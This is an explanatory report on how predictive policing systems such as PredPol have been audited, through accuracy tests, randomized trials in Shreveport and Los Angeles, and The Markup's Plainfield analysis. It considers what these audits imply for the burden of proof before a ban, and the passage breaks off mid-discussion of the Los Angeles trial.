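# What audits of predictive policing teach about evaluating high-stakes AI before a ban

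## What is predictive policing, and what kinds of audit has it had?

In predictive policing, police use statistical models to forecast where crime will happen, or who will commit it or be a victim of it, and then act on the forecasts. American police forces began using it around 2009, and forces elsewhere followed. Within fifteen years, many of the early programmes had ended, and some governments had banned the practice in whole or in part. During that time, researchers ran randomized trials, inspectors general reviewed police files, and journalists checked forecasts against crime reports.

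Predictive policing is loosely defined. The National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), the record of a workshop that the US science academies held in June 2024, lists six definitions. The broadest comes from a 2009 funding call and covers any tactic or tool that makes police more aware of people or places before a crime, which would include a pin map. Most of the debate is about algorithms that pick out particular places, times or people for police attention.

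Place-based prediction forecasts where and when crime is likely. The best-known product, PredPol, used a model adapted from the study of earthquake aftershocks. One burglary raises the chance of another nearby soon afterwards, because the same burglars return or because something about the street makes it an easy target. The software used records of past crimes to mark boxes on a map, each about 500 feet across, and police patrolled or parked in them.

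Person-based prediction produces a score or a list of people judged likely to commit crime or to suffer it. Such lists are much rarer than maps of places. *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2024), a shorter account of the same workshop from the National Academies, describes Operation LASER in Los Angeles. A person received five points for certain offences or affiliations and one more for each contact with police. Officers received pictures and details of the highest scorers and decided for themselves what to do when they met one. Such a simple formula is only loosely a prediction, but the police used it as one.

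### A prediction and a response

The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, describes predictive policing in its *Overview of Predictive Policing* (2014) as a "two-pronged approach" that combines data analysis with an intervention. Either part can fail even when the other works.

Jerry Ratcliffe, a criminologist at Temple University, told the workshop that in Philadelphia, another shooting within 400 feet was 33 percent more likely than expected in the two weeks after a shooting. The pattern was real and precise enough to act on, but the project still could not prevent repeat shootings. According to the National Academies proceedings, Ratcliffe said this was mainly because the police had too few officers to spare.

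More officers would not always have helped. A parked patrol car may deter someone from breaking into cars but not prevent an assault inside a home. Officers may also find that the forecast map shows places they already had in mind, as some did in Shreveport, Louisiana, during one of the first randomized trials. In that case, even an accurate forecast changes nothing. When a programme has no effect, evaluators distinguish implementation failure, where nobody carried it out properly, from theory failure, where the idea behind it does not work. Implementation failure is a reason to carry out the programme better and theory failure is a reason to abandon it, but a finding of "no effect" alone doesn't show which one occurred.

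Police responses to a forecast can distort measures of its accuracy. In the National Institute of Justice's *The Pitfalls of Prediction* (2013), Greg Ridgeway imagines a model that predicts a retaliatory gang shooting almost perfectly. If police arrive in time to prevent the shooting, the forecast looks like a false alarm in the data. Patrols can also inflate a model's score, because officers sent to a flagged area notice offences that nobody would have reported. In a silent test, analysts save the forecasts without showing them to officers and later compare them with recorded crimes, which avoids both distortions.

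The usual score in such a test is the predictive accuracy index, which is the share of crime that falls inside the flagged area divided by the share of land flagged. If the flagged area covers 2 percent of a city and 10 percent of the next week's burglaries happen there, the index is 5. Flagging the whole city would catch every burglary but score only 1, and it would not help anyone plan a shift.

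### The practice a forecast has to beat

Police knew that crime clusters long before they had software to find the clusters. Some studies trace half of all criminal events to a small number of addresses and street corners. Hot spot policing concentrates officers on small areas where crime has already clustered. The New York police commander Jack Maple called this putting "cops on dots".

Hot spots policing has a good record. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 65 studies containing 78 tests, and 62 of the tests reported noteworthy reductions in crime or disorder. Surrounding streets tended to benefit too, although critics had expected crime to move there. The effect was smaller in the randomized trials than in the other studies, but it was still present.

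The size of the fall in crime depends on how it is measured. The 2019 review divided the gap between two groups by the spread of the data, a convention from psychology that suits test scores better than counts of burglaries. Braga and Weisburd (2020), in *Does Hot Spots Policing Have Meaningful Impacts on Crime?*, recalculated 60 of the tests and found a fall of about 8 percent with that measure and 16 percent with a ratio of crime rates. For example, if crime drops from 100 offences to 80 in the patrolled places and from 100 to 95 elsewhere, the ratio compares 80 with an expected 95, a fall of about 16 percent.

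That figure is a benchmark for any forecast. The control areas in these studies had ordinary policing, so a vendor who shows crime 10 percent lower than under ordinary patrol has shown a smaller reduction than the average hot spot programme achieved without a forecast. Ordinary policing also relies on prediction, which is often poor. "The comparison point is not no policing," Ratcliffe told the workshop. He recalled sergeants who sent extra officers wherever they thought trouble was likely, with biases that nobody could inspect.

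In practice, hot spot policing and predictive policing overlap. In its summary of the Shreveport trial, the National Institute of Justice distinguishes hot spot policing, which sends police where property crimes have already clustered, from predictive policing, which sends them where a model expects such crimes. But the model relies mainly on past crimes, so both approaches can send police to largely the same places. Taylor and Ratcliffe (2020) open *Was the pope to blame?* by citing an earlier National Academies conclusion that the two remain hard to tell apart.

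The loose definition of predictive policing also affects counts of the evidence. Youngsub Lee of University College London and colleagues found 161 studies of place-based prediction and classed only six as randomized field tests. The other 155 ran models on old data. According to the list in the National Academies proceedings, one of the six dates from 2008 and drew partly on officers' opinions of local places; its title describes a trial of policing "crime and disorder hot spots". Another was about traffic crashes. The review therefore includes fewer than six randomized tests of the kind of software that police forces later bought.

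### From the first grants to the bans

The idea of predictive policing took shape when William Bratton, then chief of the Los Angeles police, began working with federal officials on forecasting crime. In 2009 the National Institute of Justice made seven awards, totaling $1,150,845, under its *NIJ FY09 Predictive Policing Demonstration and Evaluation Program* (2009). The grant-holders presented their plans that November at the *First Predictive Policing Symposium* in Los Angeles. *NIJ's Role in Predictive Policing* (2013) describes two phases of funding, the first for planning and the second for Chicago and Shreveport to carry out and evaluate their plans. Shreveport ran its trial in 2012. Police in Los Angeles and in Kent, England, took part in field trials of PredPol's model at about the same time, and a trial in Philadelphia followed later in the decade.

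Commercial software was spreading at the same time. PredPol grew out of work by the Los Angeles police and the University of California, Los Angeles, around 2010, and became the most widely used predictive policing product in the United States, according to the think tank R Street. Cities later began to abandon predictive policing. Los Angeles closed LASER in 2019 and dropped PredPol in 2020. Chicago gave up its list of people at risk of shooting or being shot, and Santa Cruz, the Californian city where PredPol began, passed the first American ban in 2020. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited some forecasts about individuals.

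The term "predictive policing" has faded faster than the practice. PredPol became Geolitica, and its customers passed to a larger company, SoundThinking, which sells prediction as part of a wider suite. Watford (2026), in *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind*, lists predictive models with facial recognition and number-plate readers among the automated tools that police have long used, and reports that departments now add AI to search the footage and files these tools produce.

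### Six ways to check a system

An audit, in the broad sense, is any systematic check on a system, whether by the police force that runs it or by outsiders. Predictive policing has had six main kinds. Two of them, randomized trials and matched or time-series studies, are impact evaluations, which test whether using the system changed an outcome such as crime.

| Kind of audit | Question | Example |
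|---|---|---|
| Accuracy test | Did crime happen where, or involve whom, the system forecast? | Models run over old crime records |
| Randomized trial | Did crime fall because police used the forecasts? | Shreveport; Philadelphia |
| Matched or time-series study | Did crime change more than in a similar place or group, or more than the earlier trend would suggest? | People on Chicago's list set against a comparison group |
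| Reconstruction from leaked or released records | What did the system forecast in daily use, and how often was it right? | About 23,600 forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey |
| Official inspection | What did the force do with the system, under what rules, and can it show results? | Inspectors general in Los Angeles and Chicago |
| Study of bias | On whom does police attention fall, and does it follow crime or past policing? | A simulation of drug patrols in Oakland, California |

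A good result in one row does not imply a good result in the next. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, said at the workshop that forecasting crime accurately is not the same as reducing it. A fall in crime also proves little without the right comparison. Atlanta tried PredPol in two zones in 2013, and crime fell there by 8 and 9 percent while it rose in the zones without the software. This comparison is better than a plain before-and-after figure, but the zones could have differed in other ways, such as a new commander or an unusually bad previous year, and matching can only allow for differences that somebody measured.

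Reconstructions show how police used a system and do not need the vendor's cooperation, but they cover only the records outsiders can obtain. Official inspectors can see internal files but seldom have experimental results to examine. When the Los Angeles inspector general found too little data to show that PredPol reduced crime, that finding was as much about the department's record-keeping as about the software.

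Studies of bias face the hardest measurement problem, because nobody has a full count of crime to compare with police records. Some crime is reported, as when a householder finds a broken window and calls the police. Other crime is discovered, meaning that it is recorded because an officer saw it. Drug possession is the standard example. A model trained on discovered crime can set up a feedback loop, in which forecasts direct patrols, patrols produce records, and the records shape the next forecasts. LASER had a small feedback loop built in, because officers sought out people with high scores and each contact added a point.

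### Randomization and statistical power in one invented town

Suppose a town has twenty neighbourhoods of similar size and wants to know whether patrolling forecast boxes prevents burglary. It draws lots to choose ten neighbourhoods for the new patrols, and the other ten, the control group, carry on as before. If the police chief chose instead, the patrols would start in the neighbourhoods that had the worst year. Burglary there would probably fall anyway, since more ordinary years tend to follow exceptionally bad ones. Drawing lots should also spread differences in lighting, wealth or local commanders roughly evenly across the two groups, so any gap in burglary at the end comes from the patrols or from luck.

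Now suppose officers turn up in only six of the ten neighbourhoods assigned to them by lot. An intention-to-treat comparison still includes all ten. Officers may have stayed away from the other four because they were busy with a crime wave, and leaving those places out would make the patrols look more effective than they are. Including them dilutes the result. If patrols cut burglary by 20 percent where they happen, the measured fall across all ten will be about 12 percent. A town needs that figure to know what adopting the system would do, given how its police behave.

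The remaining problem is that a small trial can miss a real effect by chance. Suppose the patrols happen everywhere and prevent a fifth of burglaries, so that the control group records about 20 over the trial and the patrolled group about 16. Counts that small often vary by four or five by chance. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Here it is about 0.1 for the usual test, which accepts a false alarm one time in twenty, so the test would miss the effect about nine times in ten. Reaching the customary 0.8 would take roughly 350 burglaries in the control group and 280 in the patrolled group, nearly eighteen times as many. A real trial would need even more, because this calculation assumes that burglaries happen independently of one another, while real ones come in bursts that make the counts noisier.

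Real trials have had the same problem as the invented town, which is too little statistical power, or chance of detecting a real effect. RAND's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* put the power of its own tests between 0.1 and 0.3. Taylor and Ratcliffe had the same problem in a city with more property crime per head than Chicago or Los Angeles, because so few crimes happen in any one small square during a shift. At a power of 0.1, a trial finds nothing 90 times in 100 if the patrols work and 95 times in 100 if they do not, so finding nothing is almost no evidence either way.

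### How much evidence is enough

Governments must still decide whether to keep using these systems, and when results are as inconclusive as these, the decision depends on which side has the burden of proof. An inconclusive result from a weak trial ends a system's use if the police must show that it prevents crime, but allows it to continue if opponents must show that it does harm.

Experts differ on where the burden of proof should lie. Lee concluded that predictive models can reduce crime, but that the evidence is not yet strong enough to outweigh the concerns about them. R Street, which reviewed much of the same evidence, recommends that police forces "adopt with caution", on condition that the tools are independently validated. Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, compared policing tools with medicines, noting that regulators weigh a medicine's risks and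 benefits before approving it, while police generally adopt technology without such a review. In the closing panel recorded by the National Academies, Jens Ludwig of the University of Chicago proposed an agency modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration to review police technology in this way.

The comparison with medicine is imperfect because patients mostly agree to take a drug, whereas nobody consents to live in an area the software flags. That seems a reason to hold predictive policing to a stricter standard. Ratcliffe's point about sergeants is a reason against doing so, because if a force turns the software off, sergeants still decide where officers go, and no one has tested their judgement either.

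Every legal response takes a position on how much the missing evidence matters. Allowing predictive policing means accepting the absence of proven harm as good enough. Requiring validation first assumes that a police force can get the missing evidence without too great a burden, which the arithmetic of the invented town makes doubtful for small forces. A ban can rest on a judgement that the evidence is already bad enough, or on the view that no reduction in crime would justify the practice. The objection that lists of likely offenders penalise people for things they have not done is of the second kind, so no trial result can answer it.

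## Do the forecasts find crime better than the maps police already use?

Police can choose patrol spots without software, so a forecast is useful only if it picks better ones. Researchers have compared PredPol's boxes, or close copies of them, with random squares, with the choices of police analysts and with simple counts of past crimes. The boxes did better than random squares, and better than analysts who worked mainly from recent crimes or known offenders. It is much less clear whether they beat a map of the past year's crimes, which a police force can make in a spreadsheet. The best-known trial did not include that comparison.

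### How the aftershock model ranks places

PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, took its aftershock model from seismologists, who call it an epidemic-type aftershock sequence model, or ETAS. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, tested a version that divides a police area into squares 150 metres on a side, about the size of a city block. For each square it estimates a crime rate:

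λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λ(t) is the expected number of crimes per day in the square at time t. The background rate, μ, is high in squares that had many crimes in the past 365 days. The sum adds a boost for each past crime in the square, where tᵢ is the time of that crime. The average number of further crimes that one crime directly sets off is θ, and ω controls how fast the boost fades. In this formula a crime raises the rate only in its own square, so a burglary just over the grid line adds nothing.

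Some invented numbers show how background rates and recent crimes affect the ranking of squares. If θ is 0.1 and ω is 0.1 per day, a crime adds 0.01 to a square's daily rate at once, and half as much a week later. Suppose a quiet square has a background of one crime a year, or about 0.003 a day. The day after a burglary, its rate is about 0.012, slightly above that of a square with a background of four crimes a year and no recent crimes. A week after the burglary, the quiet square's rate has fallen to about 0.008, and the busier square ranks above it again.

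Nobody records which crimes set off others, so the software has to estimate this. It starts from a guess at μ, θ and ω and calculates the probability that the earlier crime in each pair within a square triggered the later one. It uses those probabilities to improve the guess and repeats the process until the estimates barely change. In the trials, the software did this every day at 4 a.m. using the latest year of reports. It then ranked all the squares in a police division by estimated rate and put the top twenty on a map for each shift. Squares in the top twenty had higher estimated rates than the others, but a crime there could still be unlikely.

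### The silent tests in Kent and Los Angeles

The Kent test ran from January to April 2013 in two police divisions, Maidstone and Sevenoaks. Each day the model and a police analyst separately chose twenty squares per division for each twelve-hour shift, and officers saw neither set. The researchers dropped the days when the analyst was away, which left 58 days.

The Los Angeles test ran in the Southwest division from May 2012 to January 2013, as part of a field trial in which officers patrolled the boxes. Each day, a random draw decided whether they got the model's set or the analyst's. Mohler and colleagues scored each set on the 117 days when officers had the other one. This was a looser silent test because the model tended to choose the same boxes day after day, and officers had often patrolled them the day before. If those patrols deterred crime, the model's score is a little too low.

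The table gives the share of recorded crimes, mostly property crimes, that fell inside the chosen squares. The last three columns show simpler methods that the researchers scored afterwards for comparison.

| Police area | Aftershock model | Analyst | Count of past 7 days | Count of past 3 days | Random squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone | 9.8% (60 of 615) | 6.8% (42) | 6.2% (38) | 2.9% (18) | 0.1% |
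| Sevenoaks | 6.8% (39 of 576) | 4.0% (23) | 3.5% (20) | 3.0% (17) | 0.1% |
| Southwest | 4.7% (46 of 986) | 2.1% (20 of 933) | 2.9% (27 of 933) | 1.8% (17 of 933) | 1.0% |

The model's lead over the analysts is unlikely to be luck. In Southwest, chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in a thousand times. The evidence from each Kent division is weaker. Those results pass the usual threshold only because the researchers used a one-sided test, which checks whether the model is better but not whether it is worse. When the two Kent divisions are pooled, though, the model's total is 99 crimes to the analyst's 65, a gap that chance would rarely produce.

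The predictive accuracy index is the percentage of crimes that fall in the chosen squares divided by the percentage of the area those squares cover. In Southwest, the model's twenty squares covered 0.45 of the division's 33.96 square kilometres, or 1.32 percent, and held 4.7 percent of the crimes, which gives an index of 3.5. The analyst's index is 1.6. Random squares should score 1 by definition, although the paper's figure of 1.0 percent of crimes for them would put them slightly lower.

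Although its index was 3.5, the model missed 940 of the 986 crimes, while the analyst missed 913 of 933. *Burglary in London* (2019) describes both this index and the predictive efficiency index, which divides the crimes caught by the most that any squares of the same total area could have caught. The Los Angeles divisions never had more than 18 of these crimes in a day, so twenty perfectly placed squares would have caught them all, and the model's efficiency equals its hit rate, 0.047. The rate was even lower for an officer patrolling the squares, because the model named about 4,680 of them over the 117 days, forty a day, and only 46 crimes happened in them, or about one for every hundred squares.

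The index is also hard to compare between places. It was 85 in Maidstone and 3.5 in Southwest, yet the model's hit rate was only about twice as high in Maidstone. The rest of the difference arises because Maidstone is almost twelve times the size of Southwest, so the same twenty squares cover a far smaller share of it. Bryant, Azhar and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Evaluation of the MPS Predictive Policing Trial*, a study for London's Metropolitan Police, that a company could raise its index by drawing a wide boundary around a town, which adds empty land but no more hot spots. They also collected indexes from earlier studies and found values from about 4 to 808.

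The index also favors small flagged areas. *Considerations for developing predictive models of crime* (2020) gives an example in which a model that flags only the busiest spot outscores one that flags 11 percent of the land and catches 23 percent of the crime. A fair comparison therefore has to test every method in the same town and let each flag the same amount of land. The silent tests met both conditions, so the ratio between the model and the analyst is sound. It is still unclear how good the analysts' forecasts were.

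### A year of data against a week

The Los Angeles analysts spent an hour and a half to two hours a day placing their boxes, mostly where a few crimes had just happened. The Kent analyst spent three to four hours a day and relied on where known offenders lived and spent time. Neither method worked very well. Between 8 and 19 percent of the analysts' boxes, depending on the division, covered squares that had no crime during the experiment. In Southwest, placing boxes by a count of the past week's crimes would have predicted 27 crimes, while the analyst predicted 20.

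The weekly count was a weak baseline because it used seven days of data, while the model used a full year. Southwest had about 8 of the target crimes a day and about 1,500 squares. A week therefore brings some 60 crimes, so nearly every square has none or one, and a ranking based on those counts consists mostly of ties. A year brings about 3,000 crimes, or two per square on average, and lasting differences between squares start to show. The table fits this explanation, since the seven-day count predicted more crimes than the three-day count in all three divisions. A longer count would probably have predicted even more, but Mohler and colleagues reported no accuracy score for any count longer than seven days.

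The missing test would have been easy to run because, as the researchers note, their formula becomes a map of long-term hot spots when the boosts are removed, leaving only the background rate. The paper relies instead on earlier tests with old data in which statistical models beat ordinary hot spot maps, including one by Mohler on gun crime in Chicago.

Benslimane (2014), in *Étude critique d’un système d’analyse prédictive appliqué à la criminalité*, rebuilt the Chicago comparison from the city's public crime data. He ranked the same 150-metre squares by the number of gun crimes already recorded in each, updating the count every day. This ranking did as well as Mohler's aftershock model. On a scale where 0.5 is random and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.559 and the model 0.557, with an uncertainty of 0.01. Benslimane read Mohler's scores off a published chart, and gun crime may be a harder case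 for the model than burglary, where repeats are more common. He also plotted how tightly gun crime clusters in Chicago, and concluded that this partly explains PredPol's advertised ability to predict half of the city's gun crime from 10.3 percent of its area.

David Marsan is a French seismologist whose work on aftershocks had influenced PredPol's model. Benbouzid (2016), in *Who Benefits from the Crime?*, persuaded him to run his own algorithm on Chicago burglaries. In the best version, the aftershock part accounted for only 1.7 percent of later burglaries, and Marsan doubted that such a model could beat a smoothed hot spot map. He spent only a week on the test and did not have PredPol's code. His result is still compatible with the real clustering of repeat crimes that other researchers have found. A burglary can raise the risk next door, but that effect can add little to a map because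 most burglaries are not repeats.

The locations of the squares support the same conclusion. In Southwest, 97 percent of the model's squares were on its map again the next day, 75 percent after fifteen days and 62 percent after thirty. Of the analyst's squares, 27 percent were on the map again the next day and 3 percent after thirty days. If the fading boosts had driven the model's ranking, its squares would have dropped off the map as the boosts faded. PredPol used the slogan "More Than a Hotspot Tool", and the trial set out to show that police could keep up with moving hot spots, but most of the hot spots the model found had hardly moved.

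That is strong evidence that the background rate mostly determined the ranking, but it does not show that the boosts were useless. More than a third of the squares changed within a month, and those squares could have held a disproportionate share of the hits. Mohler and colleagues did not report hits separately for stable and changing squares.

The most recent head-to-head test is more favourable to the aftershock model. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore using real crime records. It compared PredPol's published model with two density maps, one of the past month's crimes and one of the past year's. Simulated officers patrolled where each method sent them, and each had a 50% chance of detecting any crime in the same neighbourhood. The study tested eight settings,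 which varied the number of officers, the type of crime and whether victims also reported crimes.

Averaged over the simulation's 300 days, the aftershock model detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings, and the one-month map did worst in six. But on the last day, the one-year map was ahead in six. A neighbourhood is also a much larger target than a 150-metre square. After the first day, each method learned only from crimes that its own officers detected or that victims reported, so the scores mix the quality of the forecasts with the effects of the patrols.

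Mohler and colleagues had good reason to compare the software with analysts, because analysts were the existing practice. A police force that switches to software and doubles its hits while freeing two hours of an analyst's day has gained something, whatever the reason. But if the gain comes from looking back a year instead of a week, the force could have had it for free by telling the analyst to do the same. The relevant comparison for a buyer is the best cheap method, which was a count of the past year's crimes. R Street similarly finds it hard, across the field as a whole, to isolate what the algorithm adds to a well-drawn pin map.

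The choice of comparison matters more because nobody independent ran the trial. Two of the paper's seven authors had founded PredPol, three sat on the company's advisory board, and the other two worked for the police forces in Los Angeles and Kent. The paper discloses the company ties.

### Tests by outsiders

Bryant and colleagues had no stake in any of the products they tested. They asked three companies and the Metropolitan Police's analysts to forecast four types of crime in Reading and Slough, two towns west of London, for every eight-hour shift from January to April 2015. Each could flag up to about 0.31 square kilometres per town, or roughly 1 percent of the land.

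The police model was simple enough to calculate by hand. It used only crimes from the past 21 days and gave each one three points if it was less than a week old, two in the second week and one in the third. It spread those points over the surrounding 250-metre-wide squares, with more weight on the closer ones.

In Reading, the four methods caught between 8.7 and 17.7 percent of crimes, and only the best and the worst differed by more than chance could explain. In Slough, the range was 4.0 to 10.1 percent. Two methods did better than the other two there, but the accuracy indexes did not clearly confirm this. The trial covered only 748 crimes, too few to distinguish methods of similar quality, so the lack of clear differences does not prove that the simple model was as good as the others. Readers also cannot look up the simple model's results, because the companies took part on condition of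 anonymity and the published report identifies the four methods only by letters.

Theft from the person, which includes pickpocketing, was the easiest crime to forecast in Reading, with hit rates of 13 to 54 percent, compared with 5 percent or less for burglary. When Bryant and colleagues mapped one product's successful forecasts of theft from the person, many were in the town's main shopping district, around a centre with 90 shops, where any officer who had worked in Reading would have known to look.

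The largest check on forecasts in daily use is The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023). The Markup, a news outlet that investigates technology, had found years of Geolitica's forecasts on an unsecured server. Plainfield, New Jersey, was the only city that also supplied enough records of which forecast areas officers had visited. Officials there told the reporters that the department had rarely, if ever, used the software to direct patrols, which made Plainfield a nearly perfect, though unplanned, silent test, in which forecasts are made but not acted on.

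Geolitica issued 23,760 forecasts for Plainfield between 25 February and 18 December 2018, 80 a day. The reporters removed the 129 that officers had happened to visit, which left 23,631. They counted a forecast as correct if police later recorded a crime of the predicted type, in the predicted place, during the predicted shift of about eleven hours. They widened each forecast box from 500 to 600 feet to allow for errors in the addresses, so the scoring was generous.

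Fewer than 100 forecasts, under half a percent, were correct. The share was 0.6 percent for robbery and aggravated assault, which the software treated as one type, and 0.1 percent for burglary. The forecasts predicted 34 of the 336 crimes of the types they covered, or 10 percent.

Geolitica did not respond to the findings or to repeated requests for comment. SoundThinking, which was taking over its customers, told The Markup that it had not bought the prediction code. In The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), the news story accompanying the analysis, a police captain said the department had dropped the software because it hardly used it. The story also describes a testimonial on Geolitica's website from a Plainfield sergeant about a robbery 10 feet from a forecast. With almost 24,000 forecasts, a few such matches would happen by chance.

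The Markup judged the software "slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map". By a rough calculation, that is too harsh for robberies and assaults but about right for burglaries. Plainfield covers about six square miles, so a 600-foot box is about 0.2 percent of it, and one shift is about 0.16 percent of the period. A box placed at random in space and time therefore had about a one in 300,000 chance of matching any given crime. With 5,722 forecasts, random boxes would have matched about three of the 139 robberies and assaults, and Geolitica matched 20. For burglary, random boxes would have matched about four of 116, and Geolitica matched eight, a difference that would arise by luck about one time in twenty.

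Those ratios, about seven and two, are similar to the index of 3.5 in Los Angeles. Plainfield's forecasts caught a larger share of crimes than the model did in Southwest, though they also flagged more of the city. The two studies therefore disagree less than their headlines suggest. The half-percent figure looks much worse than Southwest's 4.7 percent because it is the share of forecasts that came true, while the 4.7 percent is the share of crimes that forecasts caught. Plainfield had about one crime of the relevant types and 80 forecasts a day, so unless boxes overlapped, even a perfect forecaster issuing that many would have been right about 1.4 percent of the time.

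According to The Markup, Geolitica had warned the police in Elgin, Illinois, of this weakness, saying its software "may not be particularly effective in communities that have little crime". In Plainfield, as in Los Angeles, nobody tested whether a year's count of crimes would have predicted later crimes as well as the software did. The Markup has published its data and code, so a researcher could still count the crimes in the early months and test how well that count predicts crimes in the later ones.

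### Whether better models would help

Risk terrain modelling scores places by features such as bus stops, liquor shops and empty buildings, so it can flag a street before anyone has reported a crime there. R Street cites a systematic review that found it reliably picks out high-risk places. But it has not always beaten simpler maps. Bryant and colleagues list two studies from Little Rock, Arkansas, that compared it with ordinary hot spot methods. A density map had the highest accuracy index in one study, and a method that groups neighbouring crimes into clusters had the highest in the other.

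More data and larger models improve forecasts. *Deep Learning for Crime Forecasting* (2025) trained neural networks on crime records, data about how people move around a city and the make-up of neighbourhoods. The networks did best with all three and worst with crime records alone, but they still did not achieve both high recall and high precision for small areas and short periods. Recall is the share of crimes that a forecast catches, and precision is the share of flagged places where a crime occurs. The Plainfield forecasts had a recall of 10 percent and a precision of under half a percent. Flagging more places raises recall and usually lowers precision.

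Part of the difficulty is that police records are often imprecise about when and where crimes happened. Bryant and colleagues could place only 45 percent of domestic burglaries and 36 percent of thefts from vehicles within a single eight-hour shift, because victims often discover the crime later and don't know when it happened. They also cite a study by West Midlands Police and the University of Salford, in which only 31 percent of robberies had the correct location on file and the average error was 193 metres. That is wider than one of PredPol's squares, so a forecast could be right about the place and still count as a miss.

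## Does patrolling the predicted places reduce crime?

Randomized trials in three American cities have tested whether crime falls when police patrol the predicted places. The best known reported a 7.4 percent reduction in crime, but none gives clear evidence that the forecasts helped.

Each trial compared something different. In Shreveport, Louisiana, in 2012, three police districts used maps from a forecasting model and three used ordinary maps of recent crimes. In Los Angeles, between November 2011 and January 2013, officers spent some days patrolling boxes picked by PredPol's algorithm and other days patrolling boxes picked by a police analyst. In Philadelphia, in 2015 and 2016, fifteen districts received forecasts and tried three ways of responding to them, while five districts without forecasts carried on as usual.

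| Trial | What the random draw decided | What the forecasts competed with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shreveport | Which of six districts used forecast maps | Maps of recent crimes, with overtime patrols in both groups | 16 fewer property crimes per district over seven months, well within chance |
| Los Angeles | Whose boxes officers patrolled on each of 510 division-days | An analyst's boxes, patrolled by the same officers | About 1 percent less crime on algorithm days, well within chance |
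| Philadelphia | Which of 20 districts made which response | Ordinary policing with no forecast | 31 percent fewer property crimes with a marked car, within chance |

A division-day is one police division on one day. The Los Angeles result in the table differs from the published 7.4 percent because the two come from different comparisons.

### Forecast maps against ordinary maps in Shreveport

Shreveport's police built their own model with a federal grant. It used past crimes, calls about disorder, juvenile arrests and the time of year to estimate the chance that each 400-foot square would have at least one property crime in the next month. A map showed squares with a 40 to 60 percent chance in orange and those above 60 percent in red. Four of the six districts had high crime and two had medium crime, and within each group the department randomly assigned districts to use the forecasts or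 serve as controls. Crime over the previous three years did not differ significantly between the forecast and control districts.

The control districts had ordinary patrol and could also pay for overtime operations against property crime, which they aimed at places where crimes had recently clustered. The Shreveport experiment therefore compared policing based on forecasts with hot spot policing.

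The plan relied on commanders meeting monthly to agree on what officers should do in the coloured squares, but those meetings never happened. RAND, which evaluated the trial, reports that the two commands in charge of the forecast districts ran different programmes. Command 1, which had two of the districts, put two officers in each car and excused them from routine calls. These officers stopped people for minor offences, arrested those with warrants or serious records where they could, and asked the others about local burglaries and thefts. Command 2, which had the third district, believed that drugs drove its crime problem. It sent officers out alone, had them answer calls as well, and told them to concentrate on truancy and narcotics.

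Officers also lost interest in the programme, working 1,149 overtime hours on it in June, 1,316 in July and only 351 in December. Most of the drop came between August and September, when the total fell from 1,144 hours to 410. Nobody told RAND that the hours had fallen because the programme had worked. Command 1 lost people to holidays, illness and injuries. In Command 2, officers preferred other overtime, and there were too few cars with air conditioning for the Louisiana summer.

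Over the seven months, the forecast districts averaged 318 property crimes each, 40 fewer than in the same months of 2011. The control districts averaged 300, which was 24 fewer. Crime therefore fell by 16 more crimes per district in the forecast districts, but the standard error of that difference, which measures how far it would typically vary by chance, was 54. RAND calculated that crime would have had to fall by about 30 percent for the trial to have a good chance of detecting it, whereas hot spot programmes reduce crime by an average of 16 percent compared with ordinary policing. The control districts already had a form of hot spot policing, so any further gain from a better map would probably have been much smaller.

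Supporters of predictive policing can point to the first four months of the trial, when property crime in Command 1's districts fell by an average of 35 percent compared with their matched control districts. Command 2's district showed no significant change. RAND calls this analysis exploratory and gives several reasons for caution. The evaluators chose the four-month period partly by looking at how crime and officer hours moved together during the trial, although economic reasoning had suggested three months. They also ran 18 tests on the same data, and only two results passed a threshold adjusted for the number of tests. Crime in the two groups of districts had also differed by this much several times in the previous five years, when neither group had forecasts.

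The timing also weakens the case that the patrols reduced crime. Command 1's patrol hours fell from about 880 in August to 360 in September, yet its districts did best against their controls in September, with 27 fewer crimes each. RAND suggests that the earlier patrols may have had a delayed effect, that new daily maps of recent incidents may have helped, or that the difference was due to chance.

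The pattern then reversed, and Command 1's districts did worse than their controls, by 20 crimes each in November and 30 in December. By then the control districts had greatly increased their special operations, largely to stop people stealing Christmas presents. The forecast districts could not request these operations because the trial's rules limited them to the forecast programme. Over the whole trial, officers worked 5,999 hours on special operations in the control districts and 5,233 in the forecast districts, so the two groups differed in how much policing they had as well as in which maps they used.

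RAND offers three possible explanations for the overall result. The trial may have had too little statistical power, or the commands may have failed to carry out the programme. The theory behind the programme may also have failed, either because the forecasts added too little to ordinary crime maps or because nobody had worked out what officers should do once they reached a square.

The record supports all three, but the evidence that the maps added little is the hardest for supporters to explain away, because more planning meetings and more cars would not have made the maps more informative. The analysts first ran the model several times a week but soon cut back to once a month because it kept flagging the same squares. Command 2's leader complained that a monthly forecast would turn into ordinary directed patrol of hot spots. Officers in Command 1 thought highly of the programme, but they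 credited the focused patrols and better relations with residents, not the maps.

RAND estimates that the forecast districts spent 6 to 10 percent less, a saving of $13,000 to $20,000, even after counting the analysts' extra work. But the saving came from fewer overtime hours, which officers attributed to a shortage of staff and willing volunteers.

### Where the 7.4 percent in Los Angeles comes from

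The Los Angeles trial avoided several of Shreveport's problems. Each day, Mohler and colleagues chose at random between the two sets of boxes only after both were ready. The maps looked the same, and neither the officers nor their supervisors knew there were two kinds. Commanders encouraged officers to "get in the box" whenever they had time and left them to decide what to do there. The same officers policed the same streets under both conditions, so differences between districts or commanders could not distort the result. The trial also randomized 510 division-days, while Shreveport had only six districts to assign.

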